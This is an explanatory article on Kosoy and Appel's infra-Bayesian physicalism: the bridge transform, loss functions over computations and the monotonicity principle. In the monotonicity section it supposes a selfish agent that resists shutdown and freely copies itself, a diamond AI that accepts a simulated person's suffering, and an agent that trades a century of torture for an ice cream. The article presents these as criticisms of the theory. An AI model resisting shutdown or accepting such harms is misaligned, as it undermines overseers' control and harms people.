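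### A program that runs with some probability

Physical outcomes often depend on a program only loosely. Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical outcomes, a and b. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, and its hypothesis gives these probabilities:

| | Outcome a | Outcome b |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
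| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The program isn't running when α = {0, 1}. We can limit how probable that is by applying the second condition twice. If s sends both outputs to 0, all the weight on α = {0, 1} is kept and moves to output 0, so by the first row it can be at most 0.7 on a and 0.3 on b. If s sends both outputs to 1, then by the second row the same weight can be at most 0.2 on a and 0.8 on b. Both limits apply, so the weight is at most 0.2 on a and 0.3 on b, or 0.5 in total.

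One member of Br(Θ) that reaches this limit gives 0.2 to (0, {0, 1}, a), 0.3 to (0, {0, 1}, b) and 0.5 to (0, {0}, a). We can picture this as a world that flips a fair coin. On heads, it picks a with probability 40% and b with probability 60%, whatever the program outputs. On tails, it produces a if the program outputs 0 and b if the program outputs 1. This reproduces both rows of the table.

Proposition 2.6 gives the general rule for a single program with two outputs. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, in this case

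d = ½ (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5.

The probability that the program is not running is at most 1 − d, which is again 0.5. If the two outputs lead to entirely different outcomes, as with the calculator, d is 1 and the program is certainly running. If they lead to the same distribution, as with the rock, d is 0 and the agent can't be sure the program is running.

This limit is one-sided. Br(Θ) also includes contributions in which the program certainly runs, because the original transform always allows that a program might run in some finer detail of the world. The later conservative version drops that assumption.

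Whether a program counts as running also depends on how much physical detail the hypothesis includes. Suppose a screen shows a program's output, 0 or 1, if a fair coin lands heads and the opposite bit if it lands tails. If the physical state includes the coin, the coin and the screen together reveal the output, so the program runs. If the state includes only the screen, the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever the output is, so the program may not be running. The same loss of information could occur if the agent averaged two hypotheses, one in which the screen shows the output and one in which it shows the opposite. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately before averaging over the agent's prior.

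### Why the agent can't just use probabilities

An ordinary Bayesian would assign a probability to each output of the program, and the transform would then give the wrong result. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the program outputs 0, and its hypothesis makes a and b equally likely whatever the output is. The program has no influence on physics, so the transform should allow that it isn't running. But if s sends both outputs to 1, all the weight on α = {0, 1} moves to output 1, and the agent's single distribution gives output 1 a total of only 0.01. The transform therefore allows at most a 1% probability that the program isn't running.

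If the agent gives even odds to the outputs 0 and 1, the upper limit on the chance that the physical world settles nothing about the output rises only to 50%. For ten programs whose outputs the agent treats as independent fair coins, the limit on the chance that it settles nothing about any of them is 1 in 1,024. A set of distributions avoids this problem because it can include one in which the output is certainly 0 and another in which it is certainly 1. With that set and the same physics, the limit is 100%, as it should be.

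An agent can sensibly ask whether the universe runs a program only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. For example, an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 will always consider a program that computes 2 + 2 to be running.

### Whether manifest facts depend on who is asking

Which programs count as running depends on what the agent takes for granted, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to take the observer out of the picture. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a hypothesis allows only computational universes in some subset F of Γ, then α always lies within F. Any fact about programs that the agent takes for granted is therefore manifest. Suppose Alice has proved that a certain program outputs 0, and Bob has never heard of it. Alice will think the program is running, and Bob may think it isn't, although they live in the same world.

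Kosoy and Appel reply that Alice is part of that world. Her proof is in her brain and her notebook, and both would be different if the program had output 1. If Bob's description of the world is detailed enough to include Alice, and he knows that she reasons well, he has to agree that the program runs. On this view, Alice simply knows more than Bob about what the world contains.

This works for facts that somebody has computed, but an agent can also be certain of facts that nobody has computed. Suppose a programmer, to save time, guesses that a long simulation outputs 0 and writes that guess into an AI's prior. The AI will then count the simulation as running, though nothing in the world has computed its output. Kosoy and Appel say only that there is "possibly" a sense in which manifest facts are objective, and they leave the formal theory for later work. Kosoy conjectured that physicalist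 agents come to agree. If they don't, an AI and its user could have the same loss function and still disagree about how well things are going.

Kosoy told Filan that an agent's designer doesn't need to specify which objects run which programs. The agent starts with a prior that includes every possible link between programs and physics and favors simple hypotheses, and evidence then narrows these down. Evidence can't always distinguish between hypotheses, because a program's output never varies. Suppose a calculator displays 63 when someone enters 7 × 9. One hypothesis is that it displays the product of 7 and 9, and another is that it would display 63 whatever the product was. Both predict 63, and no experiment can change the product. The prior favors the first because the same short rule also covers thousands of other multiplications, which the second would have to list one by one.

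A hypothesis that ties the temperature of Putnam's rock to the moves of a chess program loses for the same reason. It needs a long table of correspondences and predicts nothing new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland similarly objected that one can construct such a mapping only after working out what the program does, so the rock is no help in finding out. Kosoy and Appel's answer to Putnam thus depends partly on the agent's preference for simple hypotheses, as did the choice of a map to paperclips. The case for the calculator is stronger than the case for that map, because the calculator's rule also has to predict what the display shows.

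### Why extra copies don't count

Running a program on eighty computers settles the same facts as running it on one, so the set α is the same and the agent's loss can't depend on the number of copies. Kosoy told Filan that this number isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies, and presumably they are still two copies if someone moves them into the same room. It's less clear whether a single computer counts as two copies if it calculates every byte twice in case a cosmic ray causes an error. If it does, a computer with thicker wires might also count as more than one.

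A series of small steps doesn't prove that the first and last cases are alike, and the argument about thick wires won't persuade someone who thinks that two identical people in pain are worse than one. But a loss function must assign an exact number to every case, including the machine that calculates everything twice, and it is hard to see what general rule would determine that number. Under the theory, an agent can still care about how many diamonds a single simulated history contains, because that count is part of the history.

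Copies of an agent that observe different things count separately. A physicalist agent finds itself in the world by working out which inputs the universe runs it with. Its source code is a program that takes a history as input and outputs an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its program with "red room" as the input. It supposes first that the output is "raise the left hand" and then that it is "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the agent with that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. A universe could also run the agent with both a red room and a green room as inputs, which would make two copies with different experiences. But a universe with ten copies that all see the same red room gets no more weight than a universe with one. Some people who study anthropics,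 the theory of how to reason from one's own existence, would give it ten times as much.

Quantum mechanics is a good test case because, on the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, each with its own copy of the observer. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent that measures a quantum system and records the results on a memory tape. The agent's hypothesis applies the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of quantum measurements, to each measurement separately and leaves open how the results of different measurements are correlated. The article then uses the bridge transform to find out which copies of the agent run. In a small example with a single quantum bit, copies with different observations can coexist, so the theory resembles many-worlds, but it doesn't imply that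 every branch runs. If the Born rule gives a set of observations a probability close to 0, the hypothesis allows a probability close to 1 that no copy of the agent makes any of them. If the Born rule gives the set a probability close to 1, the highest probability the hypothesis allows for this is close to 0. An agent that trusts the transform therefore expects to see roughly the statistics that physicists see. These results use the original bridge transform and still need to be checked for the conservative one.

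## Writing a loss function over computations

A physicalist agent's loss function assigns a number L(γ, α) to each computational universe γ paired with a set of manifest facts α that contains γ. Suppose p is a program that outputs 0 or 1, and a programmer wants the universe to run p and get a 1. She can set the loss to 0 if every computational universe in α assigns 1 to p, and to 1 otherwise. The loss is then 1 if p outputs 0, or if p would output 1 but nothing runs it.

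Few people have goals about a single program, so Kosoy and Appel give recipes for turning a more familiar loss, defined on complete histories, into a function of γ and α. Each recipe uses α to determine which histories the universe runs, then takes the lowest loss among them.

### A selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences, so the relevant program is its own source code. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent might want the universe to run its code with an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. The agent has to know its own code for this, which is possible through quining, a technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

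The recipe (Definition 3.1 in Kosoy and Appel's article) starts from a Cartesian loss L(d) for every complete history d. It first collects the histories that the agent experiences. A history h followed by an action a is experienced if all the computational universes in α agree on two things: the agent's code outputs a when its input is h, and it also output each earlier action in h when its input was the history up to that point. The loss is then

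L_phys(γ, α) = min max L(d),

with the minimum over all experienced histories and the maximum over all complete histories d that begin with the experienced one.

Suppose an agent can live for up to four days. Each day it finds itself either in a bath or in a cold cell, and its loss is the number of days in the cold. The universe runs three histories:

| What the agent finds | Cold days so far | Loss, best continuation | Loss, worst continuation |
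|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, bath, cold, bath | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bath, bath, bath, then nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bath, cold, then nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The maximum handles histories that end early. In the second row, nothing in the universe runs the agent's code on the fourth day. The Cartesian loss is undefined for a three-day life, so the formula fills in the missing day with the worst case, a cold cell, and the history gets a loss of 1. The third history is missing two days and gets a loss of 3. The first history is complete and needs no filling in.

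Because the agent has several copies, its loss is the minimum of the last column, which is 1, and the two worse-off copies make no difference. The first day of the second history is also an experienced history, but including it can't change the result. A shorter history has all the continuations of the longer one and others, so its worst continuation is at least as bad. If the universe never runs the agent, there are no values to take the minimum of, and the natural convention is to use the largest possible loss, which is 4 here.

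Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy has said that a loss could also add up contributions from all the programs that run, and that the minimum just seemed less extreme. In the example, each copy could contribute a credit of 4 minus its loss, and the agent's loss could be a large constant minus the total credit. The three copies would contribute 2, 3 and 1, so the agent would benefit from all of them.

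The original theory excludes some rules because it requires that the loss never rise when more computations run. An average over copies breaks this requirement. The average loss is 1 if only the second copy runs, but rises to 2 if the other two also run. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the requirement had limited the original article to agents that care only about their best-off copy, and the new version allows many other kinds of selfish loss. The requirement was slightly looser than that, since the sum of credits also satisfies it.

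### Goals about unobserved states

Suppose the diamond-making AI seals carbon in an opaque press and can see only a pressure gauge, which may read the same for diamond and graphite.

To make the loss depend on what is in the press, the programmer supplies a set of states and a transition program T. The program takes the current state, the AI's action and a variable b that stands for outside influences, such as impurities in the carbon, and it outputs the next state. She also supplies a rule E that gives the observation for each state, and a loss on complete histories that include the hidden states. Under Definition 3.2, a history is admissible if it meets three conditions:

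1. The agent experiences the visible part of the history, in the same sense as before.
2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state at that time.
3. At every step, the universe runs T on the state, action and outside influence in the history, and T outputs the next state in the history.

The loss is again a minimum over admissible histories and a maximum over their continuations.

The third condition stops the AI from taking credit for diamonds that exist only in a story. A story in which the press fills with diamond meets the first two conditions if it fits the gauge readings. It meets the third only if something in the world, such as the carbon, runs the transitions in the story.

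Because the first condition requires the AI to experience the visible part of the history, no admissible history continues after the AI stops running. As a side effect, diamonds that form later can't lower its loss. Kosoy and Appel mention another version, in which T doesn't take the AI's action as an input and the AI is not an explicit part of the states. This version should avoid the problem. The AI then influences the outcome only through the connection it believes exists between the output of its own code and the output of T. When it supposes that it acts differently, it also expects the universe to run T on different states.

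### Gliders in the Game of Life

Kosoy and Appel work out a third recipe, this one for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change in steps according to a fixed local rule. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally every four steps.

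Suppose an agent wants as many gliders as possible. Its loss is a function of complete histories of an infinite grid, but any real computer simulates only part of one. Definition 3.3 therefore works with a finite region C of space and time, together with a state for every cell in it. The relevant program T_t takes the pattern around a cell and outputs that cell's state t steps later. For one step it needs a 3×3 square, for two steps a 5×5 square, and so on. A region counts as running if it meets two conditions:

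1. If the region contains a cell at some time, it also contains all the earlier cells that could have influenced it.
2. For every cell in the region and every earlier time, all the computational universes in α agree that the program T_t, applied to the earlier pattern, outputs the state that the region gives the cell.

A glider with a border of dead cells fits in a 5×5 square. For such a square to count at step 4, the region must also contain a 7×7 square at step 3, a 9×9 square at step 2, an 11×11 square at step 1 and a 13×13 square at the start, for a total of 445 cells including the 5×5 square.

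The region must contain its own past because otherwise the second condition could be met trivially. For example, someone could describe a grid at step 4 that is covered in gliders and leave out steps 0 to 3. No program would have to output anything in particular, so the gliders would count even in a universe that ran no computations.

The loss is the minimum, over all regions that count, of the maximum over all ways to fill in the rest of the grid, including ways that break the rules of the game. Writing a promising starting position on paper therefore doesn't lower the loss, because until something computes the later steps, the loss is calculated as if they contain no gliders. The starting position has no past, so it meets both conditions in every universe. A programmer who wants the loss to depend on what the universe runs should therefore count only gliders at later steps.

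Taken literally, the definition also doesn't count gliders properly. A region can consist of separate patches, and T_t depends on the pattern around a cell but not on where the cell is. Suppose the universe runs the 445 cells of a single glider. A region with a thousand non-overlapping copies of this patch also meets both conditions, because it requires only computations that the universe already runs. The best history can therefore have any number of gliders, so the agent has no reason to make a second one. A transition program that takes a whole finite grid's state as input would avoid this, because a grid with a thousand gliders would be a different input from a grid with one.

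### Diamonds and people

For diamonds, the theory of physics that defines "diamond" replaces the rules of the Game of Life, and histories with more diamond have lower loss. A history counts if the universe runs the program that simulates the theory from that history's starting conditions. The theory will usually be incomplete, so it won't always determine what happens next. Kosoy and Appel propose treating whatever it leaves open as Knightian uncertainty, much like the outside influence b on the press.

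The recipes don't handle stochastic theories, which give only probabilities for the next state. They check whether a program outputs the next state in a history, and a stochastic theory has no single next state to compare with. A programmer could feed each random event to the program as an input, like any other outside influence, but the loss would then ignore the probabilities. A simulation in which every chance collision happened to produce diamond would count just as much as a typical one, and the minimum would favor it. This unsolved problem is significant because many useful theories of matter are stochastic.

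Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not very different from a preference for diamonds. Most of what people value involves other people and their relationships, so the loss could refer to a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Kosoy suggested to Filan that the relevant computation could be a whole society, including its members and their interactions, and that an agent could want the universe to run one kind of society instead of another. Nobody has written down the theory of people, unlike the physics that the diamond recipe starts from.

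### Choosing a policy

The bridge transform turns the agent's prior into a set B of contributions on pairs (γ, α). To evaluate a policy π, the agent supposes that it follows π and keeps only the contributions that give no weight to pairs incompatible with π. The loss of the policy is the worst expected loss among those that remain:

loss of π = max Σ θ(γ, α) · L(γ, α), over all θ in B that give weight only to pairs in C_π,

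where C_π is the set of pairs compatible with π.

The obvious definition of C_π requires γ to assign the output π(h) to the agent's code for every history h. This would prevent the agent from learning. Suppose the AI remembers ten shipments of pure carbon and wants to conclude that its supplier is the good mine. Somebody could also run the AI's code with a false memory of ten pure shipments. Under this definition, the AI's policy for that history also determines what the deceived copy does, so the AI has to consider the consequences of the copy's actions too. Since somebody could fake any memory, the AI could never rely on one.

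Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for a history only if the universe also ran every earlier step in it (Definition 1.5). In every computational universe in α, the agent's code must have output the action the agent remembers taking at each earlier point in the history. The deceived copy fails this condition because nobody ran the AI on the first nine shipments, so the AI treats that copy's behavior as an event outside its control. If a simulator instead runs the AI through all ten shipments in order, the AI is responsible for the resulting history.

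Filan asked whether sleep or general anesthesia would break the chain. Kosoy replied that neither would, because a history is only a sequence of actions and observations. If the sequence resumes where it stopped, the time in between doesn't matter. The rule does exclude memories of actions the agent would never have taken.

The definition has a second condition for agents that use an external computer. If the computer returns 42 for 7 × 9 and γ assigns 63 to that program, the agent isn't held responsible for any history that follows the error. Without this condition, the agent couldn't learn from the computer's results, for the same reason that it couldn't learn from its memories.

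Kosoy and Appel describe the definition as tentative. Their one result in its favor is that C_π doesn't depend on what π would do after impossible histories, in which the agent remembers an action that π would not have taken. They wanted the rule in order to prove that agents learn, but Kosoy told Filan that they hadn't yet proved any bounds on the agent's loss. She expected to be able to prove simple ones. For example, if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in and adds almost nothing to its loss, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

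### Recovering the ordinary loss

A physicalist agent should behave like a Cartesian one when there is a clean boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy and Appel prove this for the selfish loss (Corollary 4.3). They take any Cartesian problem in which the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, and translate it into a physicalist hypothesis. The physicalist loss of every policy then equals its Cartesian worst-case expected loss.

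The agent with two actions, two observations and three steps illustrates the proof. It has 21 histories, and the only programs considered are its code on each of them, so a computational universe is a policy. The physical states are the complete histories. Each contains three actions, which fix the policy's output after three of the 21 histories and leave the other 18 open, so the largest possible α contains 2¹⁸ (262,144) policies. The universe runs the agent only on the three histories that occur, so there is only one copy, and it lasts to the end. The minimum and the maximum then have no effect, and the loss is L(d). The bridge transform also allows smaller sets α, in which more copies run, but these can only lower the minimum and so can't affect the worst case.

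Corollary 4.5 extends this to agents that can run other programs on a computer, as long as those programs have no connection with the agent's own behavior. An agent that simulates itself on the computer should expect to experience the simulation, which makes no sense for a Cartesian agent.

The two losses also differ if someone simulates the agent in a situation that didn't occur. Suppose Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it puts a selfish agent in a warm room, with a loss of 0. On tails, it puts the agent in a cold room, with a loss of 1, simulates what the agent would have done in the warm room, and writes the answer on the wall. The Cartesian expected loss is 0.5. But on tails the universe runs both histories, because the writing on the wall depends on the agent's output in the warm room. The best-copy rule picks the warm history, so the physicalist loss is 0 whichever way the coin lands.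 Kosoy and Appel call this an artifact and expect that non-selfish agents can avoid it, for example with a loss that counts only the copies in "baseline reality", but they leave the details to later work.

Quantum mechanics produces a similar discrepancy without a simulator. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* compares the selfish loss with the ordinary expected loss, which uses the Born rule and assumes that only one result of each measurement occurs. The two differ even for a single measurement of one quantum bit. The agent's hypothesis covers every possible measurement of the joint system, not just the agent's record of its own observations, so copies that saw different results can both run, and the minimum is then the loss of the luckier one. The selfish loss is never higher than the ordinary one.

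If the agent incurs a loss at every step and can always get from any state to any other, the difference per step between the lowest achievable values of the two losses shrinks towards zero over time. If the first measurement permanently confines the agent to one part of the possible states, this difference can persist, because the physicalist loss still gives extra weight to the better branch. Even then, a policy that is close to optimal under one loss in the long run is also close to optimal under the other, since no later action can change the result of the first measurement.

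## The monotonicity principle

Because Kosoy and Appel's recipes all take the lowest loss among the histories that the universe runs, running more programs can lower the loss but never raise it. The monotonicity principle requires every loss function to have this property. A smaller set of manifest facts means that more is running, so in symbols the principle is

L(γ, α′) ≤ L(γ, α), whenever α′ is a subset of α that contains γ.

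Kosoy and Appel adopted this principle because two of their propositions imply that their agent behaves as if its loss were monotone, whatever loss the designer writes down. Plausibility was not their reason, and they call the principle's consequences odd.

### An agent can't rule a program out

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to keep the universe from running a simulation of a person in pain. If the simulation's output appears on a screen, the agent can conclude that the universe runs it. But the agent can't rule the simulation out just by searching every computer it can find and seeing no trace of it.

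The reason is Proposition 2.4. Suppose Br(Θ), the output of the original bridge transform, contains a contribution with some weight on a triple (γ, α, φ). Let α′ be a smaller subset of α that still contains γ, which means that more programs run. Then moving any part of that weight to (γ, α′, φ) gives another contribution in Br(Θ). Kosoy and Appel use the name "downward closure" both for this property, where α shrinks, and for the one in the definition of an ultracontribution, where the weights shrink.

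The proof is short. After the move, γ still belongs to the set of manifest facts, so the transform's first condition holds. The second condition deletes weight wherever the replacement universe s(γ) falls outside that set, so a smaller set means it deletes at least as much weight as before. The remaining weight is nowhere larger than it was, and Θ already includes every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of its members.

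In the earlier example of a program that influenced two physical outcomes, a and b, one member of Br(Θ) assigned probability 0.5 to the program not running. Moving all of that probability to α = {0} produces a member with 0.7 on (0, {0}, a) and 0.3 on (0, {0}, b), in which the program runs with probability 1. Moving only part of it gives the values in between, so the agent has to consider every probability of running from 0.5 to 1. For a program with no visible effect on physics, the range is from 0 to 1.

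Kosoy and Appel accept this one-sidedness because they wanted the agent's uncertainty only to narrow as it inspects the world more closely. An agent that concluded a program definitely didn't run would have to take that back if it later found some small physical feature that depends on the program.

### Why the agent's dislikes stop mattering

Proposition 3.1 shows what happens when an agent with such beliefs also reasons by worst cases. Take any loss f, monotone or not, and define

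f_max(γ, α) = max f(γ, α′), over all subsets α′ of α that contain γ.

For each outcome, f_max is the highest loss that could result if the universe ran the same programs and possibly others. It is always monotone, because a larger α has more subsets to take the maximum over. According to the proposition, f and f_max have the same worst-case expected value.

Since f_max is never smaller than f, its worst case can't be smaller either. To see that it can't be larger, take the contribution with the highest expected value of f_max, and move the weight on each pair (γ, α) to the subset α′ where f reaches its maximum. By Proposition 2.4, the result is still in the agent's set, and its expected value of f equals the original contribution's expected value of f_max.

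Suppose the diamond-making AI has a machine that would produce a diamond, but the machine's controller runs the simulation of the person in pain. The programmer sets the loss to 10 if the universe runs the simulation, plus 1 if there is no diamond. If the AI uses the machine, its loss is 10. If it leaves the machine off, there is no diamond, and the simulation might still be running somewhere, so the worst case is a loss of 11. The AI therefore uses the machine. An AI that could rule out other copies of the simulation would leave the machine off, because it would expect a loss of only 1.

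The penalty for the simulation adds 10 to the worst case of both options, because nothing the AI can build would guarantee that a program isn't running. The penalty therefore has no effect on the choice, and neither would a penalty of ten million. If the AI wants a program to run, the worst case is that it doesn't, but the AI can change that by building something whose behavior depends on the program's output.

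Before the agent evaluates a policy, it discards the contributions that conflict with that policy, and these might include the one that gives the worst case. This doesn't happen for a simulation that has no connection with the agent's own code, because the agent is responsible for the same histories whether or not the simulation runs.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that a designer might as well write a monotone loss from the start.

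### A red room and a green room

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences: being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. R is the program that computes the agent's decision after it sees a red room, and G is the same for a green room. If we ignore entanglement between the programs, the universe can run neither, only R, only G, or both. The principle then amounts to four inequalities:

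L(neither) ≥ L(R), L(neither) ≥ L(G), L(R) ≥ L(both) and L(G) ≥ L(both).

Running neither program must be the worst case, or tied for worst, and running both must be the best. The inequalities do not determine whether the agent prefers red to green, or by how much.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to like the red room and hate the green one. She starts from a loss of 5, subtracts 3 if the universe runs R and adds 4 if it runs G. Her loss violates the principle, and the agent will act on its monotone version instead:

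| What the universe runs | Designer's loss | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| R only | 2 | 6 |
| G only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

When only R runs, for example, the agent must allow for G running too, so its loss is 6 instead of 2. In the last column, running R still lowers the loss by 3, but running G makes no difference. The agent therefore keeps the designer's full liking for the red room but none of her aversion to the green one.

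### Preferences that the principle excludes

An empty universe runs the fewest programs, so no outcome can be worse than destroying everything. Adding a second universe that never interacts with ours can't make things worse, however much its inhabitants suffer. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never a disadvantage, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown and no reason to avoid copying itself.

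People don't seem to have preferences like these. Many would rather die than be tortured for years, and many would prefer an empty universe to one containing only misery.

Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist, has a related but much weaker principle. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "mere addition" for adding people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no injustice. It is hard to see how this could make an outcome worse. The monotonicity principle also implies that it doesn't, but drops the condition that the lives be worth living. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any reason to create a happy person, but the principle removes the reason not to create a miserable one, which hardly any of them doubt.

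Parfit studied mere addition because it seems to lead to a conclusion he found repugnant. His argument starts with a million very happy people and adds a million whose lives are barely worth living. It then replaces them all with two million equally happy people, at a level slightly above the previous average. Neither step seems to make things worse, but repeating them leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. The monotonicity principle supports the first step, since the universe still runs everything it ran before. It doesn't support the second, which replaces some computations with others. For example, a loss that depends only on the happiest life in the universe is monotone, and it ranks the original million above the enormous population. So Kosoy and Appel's agent doesn't have to accept Parfit's repugnant conclusion, but it does have to accept that adding miserable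 lives never makes things worse, which most people would find even more repugnant.

Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, a running collection of her brief posts, blames the paradoxes of population ethics on the assumption that people care about everyone equally and without limit. She proposes a toy model in which a person, Alice, cares less about people who are further from her socially. Two people are close if they interact a lot, with recent interactions counting for more. The distance from Alice to a stranger is the length of the shortest chain of acquaintances between them, where a close friendship is a short link. At any moment, Alice's reward is

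Σ λ^d(p) · w(p), summed over all people p,

where w(p) is the person's welfare, d(p) is their distance from Alice, and λ is a number below 1. The number of people within distance r grows at most like C^r for some constant C, and Kosoy requires λ to be less than 1/C. For instance, suppose there are three people at distance 1, nine at distance 2, and so on, each with a welfare between −1 and 1. If λ is ¼, the people at distance r together contribute at most (¾)^r. The total, including Alice herself, can't exceed 4 even if there are infinitely many people.

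This model avoids the paradoxes that come from large numbers, but it doesn't reconcile human preferences with monotonicity. Welfare can be negative, so a neighbor's misery lowers Alice's reward. The model agrees with the principle in one case, that of a universe that never interacts with ours. No chain of acquaintances connects Alice with the people there, so their weight is zero and their misery doesn't matter to her.

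### Does the problem go beyond physicalism?

In 2023 David Matolcsi argued that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, not just the bridge transform. He claimed that, given some assumptions about ethics that he considers reasonable, any infra-Bayesian agent will act as if no event had negative value.

His argument begins with the pessimism of an infra-Bayesian agent, which acts as if things were as bad as possible except where it knows a law that limits how badly they can go. It learns such laws gradually. When it sees an unbroken chair, for example, it learns that something keeps chairs intact, at least for now, so its pessimism gives it no reason to break the chair. But it has never looked inside a quark, so it acts as if quarks were full of tiny copies of every kind of suffering.

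Matolcsi then assumes that the badness of torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. He defends this with the same cases that led Kosoy to ignore the number of copies altogether, but his assumption is weaker than hers, because the badness could still grow with the square root or the logarithm of n.

Suppose somebody offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent acts as if a vast number of copies of this person were already suffering in the same way inside quarks, so one more hardly matters. Since the ice cream is a good thing, the worst case is that no copy of the child is already eating it anywhere, so the agent counts it in full and accepts the deal.

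The argument depends on how many hidden copies the agent must allow for. Suppose torturing n copies is as bad as losing a billion times √n ice creams. If N copies are already suffering, torturing one more is as bad as losing about a billion divided by 2√N ice creams. This falls below one ice cream when N exceeds about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. If the laws the agent has learned allow at most 100 hidden copies, torturing one more is still as bad as losing about 50 million ice creams, so the agent refuses.

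A Bayesian agent could also believe the universe is large enough to contain many copies of everything. But it would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so the hidden copies would reduce the importance of both. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes many copies of bad things and none of good ones, and Matolcsi sees this asymmetry as a serious weakness of infra-Bayesianism. An agent that counted each copy in full would refuse the deal no matter how many copies there were. Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives no weight to extra copies, so it would need extensive changes to accommodate such an agent.

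Kosoy replied that worst-case reasoning leads to monotonicity only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism includes this assumption because the assumption makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this good behavior matters for learning, but she doesn't know whether the assumption is necessary.

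Her reply is correct, and the agent that allows for only 100 hidden copies is an example. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent could ever learn a law that excludes hidden torture. An agent can't learn one from observation alone, because the copies that matter are by definition where it can't look. Its hypotheses would have to exclude those copies from the start, for instance by assuming that the universe runs only what its known physics requires. Matolcsi's argument therefore seems to identify a danger for infra-Bayesian agents in general, but it doesn't show that all of them are affected.

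One commenter on Matolcsi's argument proposed changing what the agent is pessimistic about. Pessimism makes sense in everyday life because most random changes do harm. Random changes to a city, for example, usually make it worse because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. But this holds only when things are better than they would be after thorough scrambling. If a student deliberately gives wrong answers on a test with five options per question, random changes to those answers would raise the score from 0% towards 20%. Meteorites hitting a minefield would make it safer by setting off some of the mines. Likewise, sabotage would probably improve a world designed to maximize suffering, and the commenter worried that an infra-Bayesian agent would expect the opposite.

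The proposal is to give a thoroughly scrambled world a utility of zero and to assume that the imaginary adversary pushes outcomes towards zero instead of towards the worst possible world. The commenter didn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs. The agent would certainly lose its guarantee. Suppose an option's expected utility could be anywhere from −10 to 1, depending on which distribution is true. The new adversary would choose a distribution that makes the expected utility exactly 0. The agent would then prefer this option to one with a certain utility of −0.1, even though the first option's expected utility could be −10.

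### Can anyone live with the principle?

Kosoy and Appel suggested four responses to the principle's conflict with human preferences in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility: humans are not perfect physicalists, something is wrong with the mathematics, death is never certain, or the principle is right and people should accept it. In a comment on the article, Kosoy gave a longer list, ordered roughly from boring to weird. A year after publication, she still considered the conflict the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

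Kosoy and Appel suggest that an apparent preference for death over suffering may really come from a prior that is biased against believing in death. An agent has never died before, so it can't have learned from experience what follows. Unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to outcomes in which it doesn't really die, and these make apparent death better than the worst case. The agent in the earlier example lives for up to four days and loses 1 for each day in a cold cell, with missing days counted as cold, so immediate death and four days in the cell both have a loss of 4. If its prior gives a 10% probability to waking up elsewhere to four days of baths after apparent death, then apparent death has an expected loss of 3.6, and the agent prefers it to the cell. Kosoy and Appel think similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish.

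This explanation can reproduce people's choices, but it gives the wrong reason for many of them. Someone may prefer death to torture because he is certain that death is the end, and the explanation fits him less well as his certainty grows.

Kosoy's weirdest suggestion is that people are confused when they think hell would be worse than death, and that people in hell may have no conscious experience. She connects this with the view that only a person's best-off future copy matters. If there is always a "dead copy" of someone, then when something worse than death happens to him, his experience continues in the dead copy and he feels nothing. A reader proposed that this supposed confusion has an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors had to avoid certain disasters almost no matter what, so we evolved an aversion to intense suffering that can outweigh the wish to live. The reader doubted that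 the resulting preference would survive reflection. But the wish to live also evolved, so we can't decide which of the two attitudes to give up by pointing out that one of them evolved.

Kosoy also points out that the universe, because of the way it is expanding, is effectively finite and can run only so many computations. An agent that places positive value on some computations and none on others will then avoid the others, because they take up room. If there is room for a hundred simulations, each simulation of misery means one fewer of happiness. Matolcsi reports that Kosoy has sometimes used this point to argue that an AI that obeyed the principle wouldn't create much suffering. Matolcsi strongly opposes relying on it. Limited room explains why an agent would choose happiness over misery, which the principle already allowed, but not why anyone would rather leave the room empty than fill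 it with misery, or refuse to create a little misery in exchange for more happiness elsewhere.

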